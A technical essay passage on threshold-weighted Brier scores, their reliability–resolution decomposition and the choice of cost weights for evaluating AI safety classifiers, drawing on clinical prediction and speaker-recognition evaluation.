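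By the same argument, the score is strictly proper when *w*(*c*) is positive almost everywhere. If *w* were zero between 0.2 and 0.4, the classifier could report 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 for a true probability of 0.3 and receive the same score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the exact condition, which is slightly weaker and requires only that every open interval of thresholds have some weight.

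Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulated models, one of which is an overconfident copy of the other. At a single threshold of 0.3, the two have the same net benefit, a standard medical measure of decision quality, because the overconfidence doesn't move any patient's prediction across 0.3. A score that spreads its weight over all thresholds, with more on the low ones, is 0.073 for the original and 0.076 for the copy. A developer who puts all the weight on one threshold therefore can't detect miscalibration that would matter if the costs changed.

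Writing the class-weighted score as an average over thresholds also shows what is wrong with class weights. Zhu and colleagues object that the Gerds version does not fit the decision framework and is hard to specify or interpret. At each threshold *c*, the score penalizes a miss by λ(1 − *c*) and a false alarm by *c*, but it still assumes that the developer flags only cases that score above *c*. With λ = 99 and *c* = 0.5, the penalty for a miss is 99 times the penalty for a false alarm, yet the developer is assumed to let through everything that scores below 0.5. No sensible developer would use that threshold with those penalties. Because the rule holds the threshold fixed, a classifier can reduce the loss from misses only by inflating its scores.

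### Repairing the class-weighted score

A developer who wants to keep the class weights can fix the score by doing the inflation in the scoring code. First transform each score to

*g* = λ*s*/(λ*s* + 1 − *s*),

then apply the class-weighted formula to *g* in place of *s*. A classifier that reports the true probability now gets exactly the *g* that minimizes the expected penalty, so the repaired score is strictly proper. The transformation adds ln λ to the log-odds of every score, which is 4.6 for λ = 99. Flores and colleagues call the same operation "odds multiplication" and use it to adjust probabilities for a change in the base rate.

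The repaired score must have a threshold weight, since every proper score has one. To find it, write *D* = 1 + (λ − 1)*s*, so that *g* = λ*s*/*D* and 1 − *g* = (1 − *s*)/*D*. The derivative of *g* with respect to *s* is λ/*D*². The penalty on a harmless item is *g*², and its slope is

2*g* × λ/*D*² = 2λ²*s*/*D*³.

By the integral for harmless items, this slope must equal *s* × *w*(*s*). Therefore

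*w*(*c*) = 2λ²/(1 + (λ − 1)*c*)³.

Harmful items give the same answer. Their penalty, λ(1 − *g*)², has slope −2λ²(1 − *s*)/*D*³, which equals −(1 − *s*) × *w*(*s*), as required. When λ = 1, the weight is 2 at every threshold and the score reduces to the Brier score.

For λ = 99, the weight falls from 19,602 at *c* = 0 to about 2,525 at 0.01 and 0.16 at 0.5. About 75% of the total weight lies below 0.01, compared with 1% for the ordinary Brier score. The mean threshold under this weight is exactly 1/(1 + λ), or 0.01. This is because a harmless item with a score of 1 has a penalty of 1, which is the integral of *c* *w*(*c*) over all thresholds, and a harmful item with a score of 0 has a penalty of λ, which is the integral of (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*). The two integrals add up to the total weight, 1 + λ. Weighting harmful cases therefore makes the mean threshold match the developer's cost ratio, but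 the shape of *w*(*c*) comes from the squared error, and a developer may have reasons to choose a different one.

The next table compares the three scores on the 10,000 requests with λ = 99. The last two columns are per unit of weight. The "inflated" classifier reports *g* where it should report *s*.

| Classifier | Ordinary Brier | Class-weighted | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.00682 | 0.25685 | 0.07361 |
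| Inflated | 0.05531 | 0.07361 | 0.41987 |
| Version B1 (0.90 for a risk of 0.60) | 0.00727 | 0.23480 | 0.07362 |
| Version B2 (0.005 for a risk of 0.02) | 0.00684 | 0.25920 | 0.08717 |
| 0.5 for every request | 0.25000 | 0.25000 | 0.49010 |

The class-weighted score ranks the inflated classifier first and the calibrated one below a constant prediction. The repaired score ranks the calibrated classifier first. It also ranks B1 ahead of B2, the same order a developer with a cost threshold of 0.01 would choose. B1's error adds almost nothing to the penalty, while B2's raises it by 18%.

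### When some harms are worse than others

So far every miss has counted the same. But an agent that overwrites a backed-up file does much less damage than one that deletes the only copy of a production database, and a developer may want the score to reflect this. Whether it is safe to weight misses by damage depends on when the developer sets the weight.

The score stays proper if the weight depends only on something known before the outcome, such as which tools the agent has. For example, the developer might multiply the whole squared error by 10 for any action by an agent that can write to the production database, whether or not the action turns out to be harmful. The expected penalty for each such action is then 10 times as large, but the true probability still minimizes it. The cost ratio λ can also vary from agent to agent, as long as the developer uses the repaired score.

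The classifier also needs the information used to set the weights. For example, two kinds of agent might send equal numbers of actions that look identical to the classifier. Actions from agents with database access are harmful 4% of the time and have a weight of 10, and the others are harmful 2% of the time and have a weight of 1. The true probability given what the classifier sees is 0.03, but the score that minimizes the weighted penalty is (10 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02)/11, or about 0.038. Giving the classifier the agent's list of tools removes the problem.

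Now suppose the developer waits to see how bad the harm was and sets the weight accordingly, with 1 for a harmless action, 10 for a mild harm and 100 for a grave one. Take an action with a 4% chance of mild harm, a 1% chance of grave harm and a 95% chance of being harmless. The expected penalty is

(0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100)(1 − *s*)² + 0.95*s*² = 1.4(1 − *s*)² + 0.95*s*²,

which is lowest at *s* = 1.4/2.35, or about 0.60. The true probability of harm is 0.05. Reporting 0.60 cuts the expected penalty from 1.27 to 0.57, so the rule strongly rewards a twelvefold exaggeration.

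*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result, which it credits to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011). Multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The best strategy is then to multiply each outcome's probability by its weight and rescale the results to sum to 1. A classifier that gave probabilities for all three outcomes in the example would do best to report 40% harmless, 17% mild and 43% grave, although the true chance of grave harm is 1%.

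The simplest fix is to estimate the severity in advance. When this kind of action turns out harmful, its average weight is 1.4/0.05 = 28. If a developer sets λ to 28 for such actions and uses the repaired score, the rule is proper and the best report is again 0.05.

Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, found a repair that keeps the weights on the outcomes. The scoring code multiplies the reported probabilities by the weights, rescales them to sum to 1, scores the result with any proper rule, and multiplies that score by the weight of the outcome that occurred. With only two outcomes, harmful and harmless, this is the same as the log-odds repair. With three outcomes, the classifier must report separate probabilities for mild and grave harm. The scoring code turns a report of 95%, 4% and 1% into 40%, 17% and 43%, so exaggerating the report doesn't improve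 the classifier's expected score.

This repair fails if the developer gives harmless outcomes a weight of zero, perhaps because only harms seem to matter. Rescaling then removes the overall probability of harm. A classifier that reports 4% mild harm and 1% grave harm gets the same penalty as one that reports 0.04% and 0.01%, since both imply an 80% chance that a harm, if it occurs, is mild. Allen (2023) warns about this problem in *Weighted scoringRules* and adds that the score is undefined when a forecast gives zero probability to the outcomes with positive weight. Holzmann and Klar solve the problem by adding a second proper score for whether a harm occurs. Giving harmless outcomes a small positive weight also works.

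### The forecaster's dilemma

A developer who judges a classifier only by its incidents is in effect giving harmless items a weight of zero. Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. They cite the Italian scientists who were convicted of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake and acquitted by the country's Supreme Court in 2015.

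In their simulation, one forecaster knows the true distribution of each outcome, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist looks better. Proper weighted scores that emphasize the same large outcomes correctly rank the first forecaster as better.

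The calibrated classifier in the 10,000-request example would do badly in such a review too. Its average score on the 100 harmful requests is only 0.32, and 25 of them scored 0.02 or less. An incident reviewer would probably call this a systematic underestimate of risk, although every score matches the observed frequency. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates this mistake with supermarket sales. An item that sold nothing on a given day always had a forecast above zero, because no forecast can be negative, so anyone who checks only unsold items will always find forecasts that were too high. The solution is to group items by their forecast before looking at the outcomes, as Murphy's reliability term already does.

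Even a proper weighting may bring little benefit. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score at telling a true forecast from a false one. Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations omit the case weighting is meant for, where one forecast is good in the region that matters and poor elsewhere. Allen likewise points out that proper scores all give the perfect forecast the best expected score but can rank two imperfect ones differently. Holzmann and Klar's case seems closer to that of safety classifiers, which are all imperfect and, like B1 and B2, can go wrong in different regions.

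## What threshold weighting does to reliability and resolution

Every threshold-weighted Brier score is proper, including the repaired class-weighted one, so Bröcker's general decomposition applies to all of them. Zhu and colleagues write out the result. Its three terms have the same roles as Murphy's, but their sizes depend on the weight function *w*(*c*). Changing the weight can therefore change which of two classifiers looks worse calibrated, and which looks better at detecting harm, even though the classifiers stay the same.

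### The weighted terms

Take a group of requests with score *s*, of which a share *f* is harmful. As before, the developer takes the wrong action only at cost thresholds *c* between *s* and *f*. Suppose *s* is below *c* and *f* is above it, so the developer lets the group through. With the charges from the last section, this costs (1 − *c*)*f* per request on average, while flagging would have cost *c*(1 − *f*). The difference is *f* − *c*. In the opposite case the developer flags a group that should go through, and the difference is *c* − *f*. The divergence is therefore

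*d*(*s*, *f*) = ∫ |*c* − *f*| *w*(*c*) d*c*, over the thresholds between *s* and *f*,

and the terms of the decomposition are

weighted reliability = Σ (*n*/*N*) *d*(*s*, *f*),

weighted resolution = Σ (*n*/*N*) *d*(*b*, *f*),

weighted uncertainty = the mean penalty for giving every request the base rate *b*.

With a constant weight of 2, the integral is (*s* − *f*)² and these terms reduce to Murphy's. The figures below from Zhu and colleagues use a scale that halves the ordinary Brier score.

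If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, *s* equals *f* in every group, so the interval between them has no length and reliability is zero for any *w*. If *w* is positive everywhere, reliability is zero only in that case. Whether a classifier counts as calibrated therefore does not depend on which strictly proper weighting is used. The repair is also the same for all of them, which is to replace *s* with *f*, so a developer can recalibrate with a lookup table before deciding how much a miss matters. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) similarly reports that when recalibration must keep the scores in order, a single mapping minimizes every proper score on the data used to fit it. A one-to-one relabelling still leaves resolution unchanged.

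Some comparisons hold for every weight. Suppose two versions of a classifier sort requests into the same groups, and in each group the first version's score lies between *f* and the second version's score. The interval from *f* to the first version's score is then inside the interval from *f* to the second's, so the first version's reliability penalty can't be larger. B1 and B2 make their errors in different groups, though, and in such cases which classifier has the larger penalty depends on the weight.

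### B1 and B2 again

B1 gives a score of 0.90 to 50 requests, 60% of which are harmful. This error changes decisions only at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.90, or cost ratios between about 0.67 and 0.11, so it hurts only developers who think a false alarm is at least 1.5 times as bad as a miss. B2 gives a score of 0.005 to 800 requests, 2% of which are harmful. This error changes decisions at thresholds between 0.005 and 0.02, or cost ratios between 199 and 49.

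The ordinary Brier score counts all these thresholds equally. Since B1's interval is 20 times as wide as B2's, B1 has 25 times the reliability penalty even though its error affects far fewer requests. For the repaired score with cost ratio λ, the integral works out to

*d*(*s*, *f*) = λ²(*s* − *f*)² / (*D*(*f*) *D*(*s*)²), where *D*(*x*) = 1 + (λ − 1)*x*.

The denominator grows quickly with the score and the true rate of harm, so errors at the top of the scale count for less as λ rises. With λ = 99, the denominator is 59.8 × 89.2², or about 476,000, for B1 and 2.96 × 1.49², or about 6.6, for B2. B2's reliability penalty is then about 2,900 times B1's. The two penalties are equal at a cost ratio of about 3.5, so even a moderate preference for avoiding misses can reverse the ordinary ranking.

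The next table gives each term as a percentage of the uncertainty under the same weight, because the raw numbers are in different units. The last row puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.01, a case discussed below.

| Weight | Resolution, all versions | Reliability, B1 | Reliability, B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | 31.1% | 4.5% | 0.18% |
| Repaired score, λ = 99 | 70.6% | 0.002% | 5.4% |
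| Threshold of 0.01 only | 81.8% | 0% | 8.1% |

Zhu and colleagues constructed a similar pair of models, which they call Set B, with a million simulated cases, half of them positive. One model exaggerates the high risks by adding 1 to the log-odds of every true risk of at least 0.5, and the other understates the low ones by subtracting 1 from the log-odds of every true risk below 0.5. A third model predicts the true risks. Because the simulation is symmetric, the unweighted score gives both distorted models the same reliability penalty, 0.0072.

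Under a Beta(2,5) weight function, which has a mean of 0.29 and favours low thresholds, the penalty fell to 0.0009 for the model that exaggerates high risks and rose to 0.0158 for the one that understates low risks. Under the more concentrated Beta(4,8), which has a mean of 0.33, the penalties were 0.0006 and 0.0168. Resolution was the same for all three models under each weight. Both weights are much milder than the one for λ = 99, but the two models' penalties still differ by a factor of about 18 or more.

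*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph that can show where the penalty comes from. It plots two curves against the cost threshold. The upper curve is the cost of acting on the scores as they are, and the lower curve is the cost with the best possible cutoff at each threshold. The area between them is the calibration loss in the ordinary Brier score, and the height of the gap at each threshold shows which developers bear that loss. For B1 the gap runs from 0.60 to 0.90. For B2 it runs from 0.005 to 0.02, so on a linear axis it would be a thin strip at the left edge.

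### Resolution changes as well

The weight affects resolution as well as the calibration term. The groups stay the same, but the value of telling two of them apart depends on which decision-makers would treat them differently.

The 9,000 requests in the bottom group account for only 2% of the resolution in the ordinary Brier score, but 48% with λ = 99. Only 0.1% of those requests are harmful, compared with 1% of all requests. Knowing this lets a developer with a threshold between 0.001 and 0.01 stop flagging them. The ordinary score places less than 1% of its weight on that range, while the weighted score places most of its weight there. A classifier therefore improves its weighted score mainly by identifying requests that are safe enough to let through.

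This also settles a comparison that the Brier and logarithmic scores did not, at least for this developer. Merging the top two groups removes 11% of the ordinary resolution, and merging the bottom two removes 0.9%. With λ = 99, the losses are about 0.01% and 18%, respectively. Merging the top groups matters so little because a developer who flags everything above 0.01 will flag a request whether it is 30% or 60% likely to be harmful.

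In another simulation, Set A, Zhu and colleagues compare two calibrated models that look identical on the usual measures. Half the cases are again positive. In Model 1, a marker has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 among positive cases, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among negative cases. In Model 2, the marker has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 among positive cases, and the same distribution as in Model 1 among negative cases. Each model converts the marker into the true risk.

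| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Unweighted score | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Unweighted resolution | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Weighted score, Beta(2,5) | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Weighted resolution, Beta(2,5) | 0.036 | 0.059 |

The models tie because Model 2 is equivalent to Model 1 with the classes swapped. If we double Model 2's marker and subtract the result from 2, the negatives have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, like Model 1's positives, and the positives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like Model 1's negatives. When the classes are equally common, this swap changes neither the AUC nor the ordinary Brier score. Model 1 is good at finding cases that are almost certainly positive, and Model 2 is equally good at finding cases that are almost certainly negative. A developer who fears misses needs Model 2's skill more, and the low-threshold weight rewards it.

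Raw resolution is not comparable across weights because the weight also changes the uncertainty. In Set B, weighting with Beta(4,8) raises the true model's resolution from 0.0250 to 0.0345, an increase of more than a third, but it also raises the uncertainty from about 0.125 to 0.158. As a share of uncertainty, resolution rises only from 20% to 22%.

### The H measure

Dividing by the uncertainty gives what Zhu and colleagues call the scaled weighted Brier score:

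scaled score = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that always reports the base rate. For a calibrated classifier, it equals the detection measure David Hand proposed in 2009 as an alternative to the AUC.

Hand's complaint about the AUC was that it hides a choice of costs. If a developer always used the best cutoff for each cost threshold, the AUC would be a function of a weighted average of the resulting costs. The weights in this average depend on how the classifier's own scores are distributed. So two classifiers compared by AUC are, in effect, judged by two different views of how bad a miss is. The H measure uses the same kind of average but makes the user fix the weights, *w*(*c*), in advance. It then rescales the average cost *V* to

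H = 1 − *V*/*V*max,

where *V*max is the average cost for scores that carry no information.

Zhu and colleagues show that *V*max is exactly the weighted uncertainty. When scores are calibrated, the best cutoff for a cost threshold *c* is *c* itself, so *V* is the weighted Brier score and H is the scaled score. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves a related result for uniform weights, in which the average cost with the best cutoffs equals the part of the Brier score that remains after calibration loss is removed. (To allow for scores that are out of order, it uses the convex hull of the ROC curve, which is the curve with its dents filled in.)

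Both models in Set A are calibrated, so their H measures can be calculated from the table. With Beta(2,5) weights, the H measures are about 0.27 and 0.45, even though the models have equal AUCs.

H and the scaled weighted score differ when scores are miscalibrated. H always uses the best cutoff, whatever its numerical value, so it ignores any distortion that keeps the scores in order. With Beta(2,5), all three models in Set B have an H of about 0.19. The scaled weighted score is also about 0.19 for the true model, but only 0.07 for the one that understates low risks. A developer who plans to tune the cutoff on new data could reasonably use H, but one who plans to compute it from the costs needs the scaled score, which falls below H by the amount that miscalibration will lose them.

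### A model that detects better but is worse calibrated

Zhu and colleagues also test the weighted score on medical data where one model detects better and another is better calibrated. Men under surveillance for prostate cancer have repeated biopsies, which are invasive and can cause infection. A risk model could let some men skip their next biopsy. Zhu and colleagues assume that missing a high-grade cancer is seven times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, so the cost threshold is 1/8.

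The data cover 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 patients, and the authors set aside half of the patients for validation. They fitted one model to the real biopsy results. For another, called S2+, they simulated a clinic that gets 15% of results wrong in each direction, then added a simulated predictor that is informative about the cancer. S2+ therefore ranks patients better than the first model but was trained on inaccurate labels.

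| | Model with correct labels | S2+ |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Observed cancers / predicted cancers | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Unweighted score | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Weighted score, Beta(2,8) | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Net benefit of skipping biopsies at 1/8 | 0.16 | 0.037 |

The model with correct labels has a slightly better unweighted score, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Its weighted score is clearly better because of where the label errors fall. At the simulated clinic, a patient without cancer still has a 15% chance of a positive result, which is above the threshold of 1/8. A model that learned these labels perfectly would therefore recommend a biopsy for every patient. S2+ is not that extreme, but its errors are largest at the decision threshold.

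The authors conclude that the model with correct labels is better for this use, and that poor calibration in the relevant range can outweigh better detection. That is right if the hospital has to use the scores as they are. But the comparison reports only total scores for these models, not their reliability and resolution, and here the decomposition would have been useful. If the true risk is *p*, the faulty labels are positive with probability 0.15 + 0.7*p*, and a hospital that knew this could subtract 0.15 from each score and divide by 0.7. After that correction, or a recalibration on a sample of accurate biopsies, S2+ would probably be the better model. (Only probably, because Set A shows that AUC is a poor guide to weighted resolution.)

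### Putting all the weight on one threshold

A developer with a single, well-understood cost ratio might want to put all the weight on the matching threshold, *c*. The score is then just the cost of the decisions made at *c*. We can measure that cost in false alarms, so at *c* = 0.01 a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 99.

In the 10,000-request example, the calibrated classifier flags 1,000 requests. It raises 909 false alarms and misses 9 harmful requests, for a total cost of 909 + 9 × 99 = 1,800 units. Giving every request a score of 0.01, the base rate, costs 9,900 units whether the developer flags everything or nothing. The uncertainty is therefore 9,900, and the resolution is 9,900 − 1,800 = 8,100.

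B1 flags the same 1,000 requests, so its reliability penalty is zero. B2 lets through the 800 requests with a true risk of 0.02. This causes 16 extra misses, which add 1,584 units of loss, and avoids 784 false alarms, which removes 784 units. The net increase is 800 units, all in the reliability term.

Reliability now measures only the loss from scores that fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so a reliability penalty of zero no longer implies calibration. Suppose a third version gives the four groups scores of 0.009, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Only 2% of the second group is harmful, so 0.97 is far too high as a probability. But every group is on the correct side of 0.01, so the penalty is still zero. In the ordinary Brier score, this version has a reliability penalty of 0.080, about eight times the uncertainty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* notes that a score with one threshold is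 proper but not strictly proper.

The split between reliability and resolution is still informative, however. Compare B2 with the classifier that merges the bottom two groups and scores all 9,800 of those requests 0.0026. Both let the same requests through and cost 2,600 units, but B2 has a resolution of 8,100 and a reliability of 800, while the merged classifier has a resolution of 7,300 and a reliability of zero. A developer can recover the 800 units from B2 by changing one number, but can't recover them from the merged classifier, because its scores no longer show which 800 requests are riskier. A log that records only which requests were flagged would not distinguish the two cases, so the scores are worth keeping.

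### Detection costs in speaker recognition

Researchers in speaker recognition have worked with this limit for a long time. Their systems decide whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of them since 1996, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. The main measure is a detection cost:

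cost = *C*miss × *P*target × (miss rate) + *C*fa × (1 − *P*target) × (false-alarm rate).

Here *C*miss and *C*fa are the costs of the two errors, and *P*target is an assumed base rate, which need not match the test data. In its plan for the 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) sets both costs to 1 and uses base rates of 0.01 and 0.005. It then divides the expected cost by that of accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is lower. At a base rate of 0.01, the result is the miss rate plus 99 times the false-alarm rate. This weights false alarms much more heavily than misses, the reverse of the usual situation in AI safety, but the algebra is the same.

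Each system submits a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the recording is if the person is present than if not. NIST computes the *actual* cost at a fixed threshold determined by the costs and the base rate, and the *minimum* cost at whichever threshold is best on the test data. The difference is the calibration loss. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, treat the minimum as the reference for ideal calibration and call a system very well calibrated if its actual cost is close to it. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that speech researchers had used this kind of calibration loss for almost two decades.

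In the first invented data set, with 100 requests and a cost threshold of 0.01, classifiers A and B both have an actual cost of 90 units. The method separates them by how much of that cost is calibration loss. A's minimum cost is 10 units, so the other 80 are calibration loss, while B's minimum cost is 90 units, so it has no calibration loss.

The minimum cost differs from Murphy's recalibrated score because the evaluator can move the threshold but can't reorder the scores. The reversed classifier from the 10,000-request example shows the difference. All its scores are above 0.01, so the developer flags everything and incurs a cost of 9,900 units. No other cutoff lowers that cost, because the riskiest requests have the lowest scores, so the minimum is also 9,900 and the calibration loss is zero. Murphy's decomposition would give full resolution of 8,100 units and a reliability penalty of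 8,100. The speaker-recognition method counts the reversal as a detection failure, as the AUC does.

Speaker recognition also has experience with what happens when the threshold moves. Brümmer and de Villiers combine the costs and the base rate into an "effective prior", the base rate that would lead to the same decisions if both errors cost the same:

effective prior = *P*target × *C*miss / (*P*target × *C*miss + (1 − *P*target) × *C*fa).

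NIST's effective prior was about 0.092 from 1997 to 2008 and changed to 0.001 in 2010. Brümmer and de Villiers write that participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems for the new setting. With one known threshold, a team could pass the calibration test by finding the best cutoff on old data and adding a constant to every score so that the cutoff matched NIST's threshold. The rest of the scale could be arbitrary. When the evaluator tries a range of thresholds, a constant shift is not enough, because the spread and finer shape of the scores also matter.

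Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, had already proposed averaging the cost over a range of applications, and showed that the result also splits into discrimination and calibration parts. Their measure, Cllr, is a version of the logarithmic score. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) uses the relative gap between the actual and minimum Cllr as the percentage of the loss due to miscalibration. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) concentrates the average on applications that need very few false alarms. NIST's current measure averages the costs at only two thresholds, so it would miss any error that doesn't affect either.

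An AI developer is likely to face the same problem. A guard that passes at a threshold of 0.01 may fail at 0.002 when the developer connects it to a more dangerous model, and testing only at 0.01 would not detect that failure.

### Is weighted reliability still calibration?

One could object that the weighted reliability term no longer measures calibration. Only 60% of the requests that B1 scores 0.90 are harmful, yet the weighted penalty is just 0.002% of uncertainty. The term measures regret, meaning the loss a developer could have avoided by relabelling the scores. Regret depends on what the developer cares about, which should not affect whether a score counts as accurate.

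The objection matters in practice because people use scores for more than one decision. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.90 may treat the request as almost certainly harmful. Another team may use the score to decide whether to suspend an account. A false alarm can be worse than a miss in that decision, and B1's error falls in the range that would affect that team. A company that sells a guard to other developers does not know those developers' cost ratios.

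Some researchers accept the description and don't see it as a problem. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) argues that decision cost is a fair way to judge calibration, since the purpose of calibration is to make cost-effective decisions. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* defines a system as miscalibrated if some transformation of its scores would lower the expected cost. The most common alternative is expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between scores and observed frequencies. The paper criticizes ECE because developers can't use it to tell how much they would gain by fixing the miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that a classifier's probabilities should be judged by the expected value of a proper score, with calibration metrics used only for diagnosis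 during development.

The unweighted measures aren't neutral either. Murphy's reliability is also a regret, averaged over developers whose cost thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. ECE does not involve costs, but it still needs a rule for adding up errors of different sizes. Under that rule, B1 and B2 are almost equally miscalibrated, at 0.0015 and 0.0012, while they differ by a factor of 25 under the Brier score and 1.5 under the logarithmic score. The objection is right that weighted reliability is regret, but no single number measures the amount of miscalibration without some judgment about which errors matter.

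A reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of harm against the score, avoids that judgment. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends showing the diagram beside the ROC curve and the graph of costs at each threshold. A developer can also show it beside the weighted terms, using the weighted reliability to decide whether recalibration is worthwhile and the unweighted diagram to check whether the scores can be read as probabilities.

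On a reliability diagram with the usual scale from 0 to 1, B1's error is obvious because its point is at 0.90 and should be at 0.60. B2's point is at 0.005 and should be at 0.02, a gap that a reader could easily mistake for the thickness of the line. Brümmer and de Villiers had the same problem with their cost plots and switched the horizontal axis to log-odds so that the interesting regions would not be squeezed against the edges. With log-odds on both axes of a reliability diagram, B1's score is 1.8 units too high and B2's is 1.4 units too low, so both errors are easy to see.

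## Choosing weights that match the real cost of missed harms

The examples so far have assumed a cost ratio. In practice somebody has to choose it, and people working on the same product can easily disagree by a factor of ten. A developer can turn such opinions into a weight function by stating a cost ratio λ, converting it to a threshold *c* = 1/(1 + λ), and spreading the weight around *c* to allow for disagreement or differences between settings.

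### From a stated cost to a weight

For grave misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, suppose that a false alarm costs $1 in lost time and goodwill, that one missed request in a million contributes to an attack, and that an attack costs $100 million. The average miss then costs $100, so λ is about 100 and *c* is about 0.01. But the one in a million is a guess. Colleagues might instead estimate one in two million, which gives a ratio of 50, or one in 200,000, which gives 500. Their thresholds would be about 0.02 and 0.002.

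With mildly abusive text, a miss means that somebody reads an insult, and a false alarm means that the filter deletes a joke between friends. A team might think a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, with opinions ranging from equally bad to four times as bad. Those estimates give a central threshold of 1/3 and a range of 0.2 to 0.5.

Few people can put a number on how bad an insult is, so it may be easier to ask them for decisions. Zhu and colleagues suggest adapting a procedure by Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2010), in which physicians learn the decision framework, see patients with their estimated risks, and reveal their thresholds by choosing whether to treat each one. A safety team could do the same with requests and calibrated probabilities of harm. A reviewer who allows requests at 1% and flags them at 3% has a cost ratio between 32 and 99. The method probably works less well for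 grave harms, because reviewers would have to distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk, which most people find hard.

The spread may describe real variation, as when a guard's customers have different costs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, where a reasonable threshold might be 0.1 for a young patient and 0.2 for an old one. The spread may instead describe one developer's uncertainty about a single ratio. If there are only a few known settings, no smooth curve is necessary, and in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues recommend a plain average over those settings.

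### A point, a Beta density or an interval

A developer who is sure of the cost ratio can put all the weight on one threshold. When the ratio is uncertain, Zhu and colleagues spread the weight using Beta densities, which are proportional to *c*^(α−1) × (1 − *c*)^(β−1) and peak at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) when α and β are above 1. Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) both peak at 1/8, the threshold for a cost ratio of 7. Beta(3,15) is narrower, with 95% of its weight below about 0.33, compared with about 0.43 for Beta(2,8).

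In their prostate cancer data, the location of the weight mattered more than its exact spread. They compared a model trained on correct labels, one trained on labels that missed 25% of cancers and wrongly reported cancer in 5% of healthy patients, and one trained on labels that were wrong 15% of the time in each direction. The choice between Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) hardly mattered. The models scored 0.088, 0.091 and 0.10 respectively under Beta(2,8), and 0.084, 0.087 and 0.099 under Beta(3,15), so their order was the same. Under Beta(4,3), which favors thresholds above 0.5, the two models with faulty labels tied at 0.091.

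However, the peak of a Beta density is a poor guide to where most of its weight lies. About 69% of the weight of Beta(2,8) lies above its peak at 1/8, and its mean is 0.2, which corresponds to a ratio of only 4. Similarly, a developer who wants a peak at 0.01 for grave misuse might choose Beta(2,100), but 73% of its weight is on ratios below 99, and only about 0.5% is on ratios above 999.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose a bounded interval instead. The developer names the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and gives equal weight to everything between them. The score needs only two ordinary Brier calculations:

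score = [mean of (clip(*s*) − *y*)² − mean of (clip(*y*) − *y*)²] / (*c*₂ − *c*₁).

Here "clip" raises any value below *c*₁ to *c*₁ and lowers any value above *c*₂ to *c*₂. With an interval from 0.002 to 0.02, a harmful request that scores 0.30 gets no penalty, because it would be flagged at every threshold in that interval.

They argue that practitioners can judge when a threshold is too low or too high, but can't easily choose or justify the parameter that controls a Beta density's spread. The main text doesn't test this on practitioners. A partial remedy is to convert the density's percentiles back into cost ratios and ask whether they are plausible, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) advises. For Beta(2,10), the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles correspond to ratios of 29, 5.8 and 1.7. For Beta(2,100) they are about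 282, 59 and 21, so the colleague who said 500 would see at once that the density gives almost no weight to that view.

The next table applies all three shapes to the 10,000 requests from earlier sections, treating them first as possible grave misuse and then as possible insults. Each figure is a percentage of the uncertainty under the same weight. As before, version B1 outputs 0.90 when the risk is 0.60, and B2 outputs 0.005 when the risk is 0.02.

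| Weight | Resolution | Reliability, B1 | Reliability, B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave misuse: point at 0.01 | 81.8% | 0% | 8.1% |
| Grave misuse: Beta(2,100) | 74.2% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Grave misuse: interval 0.002 to 0.02 | 76.7% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Insults: point at 1/3 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insults: Beta(3,5), which peaks at 1/3 | 26.5% | 0.6% | 0.002% |
| Insults: interval 0.2 to 0.5 | 23.1% | 0% | 0% |

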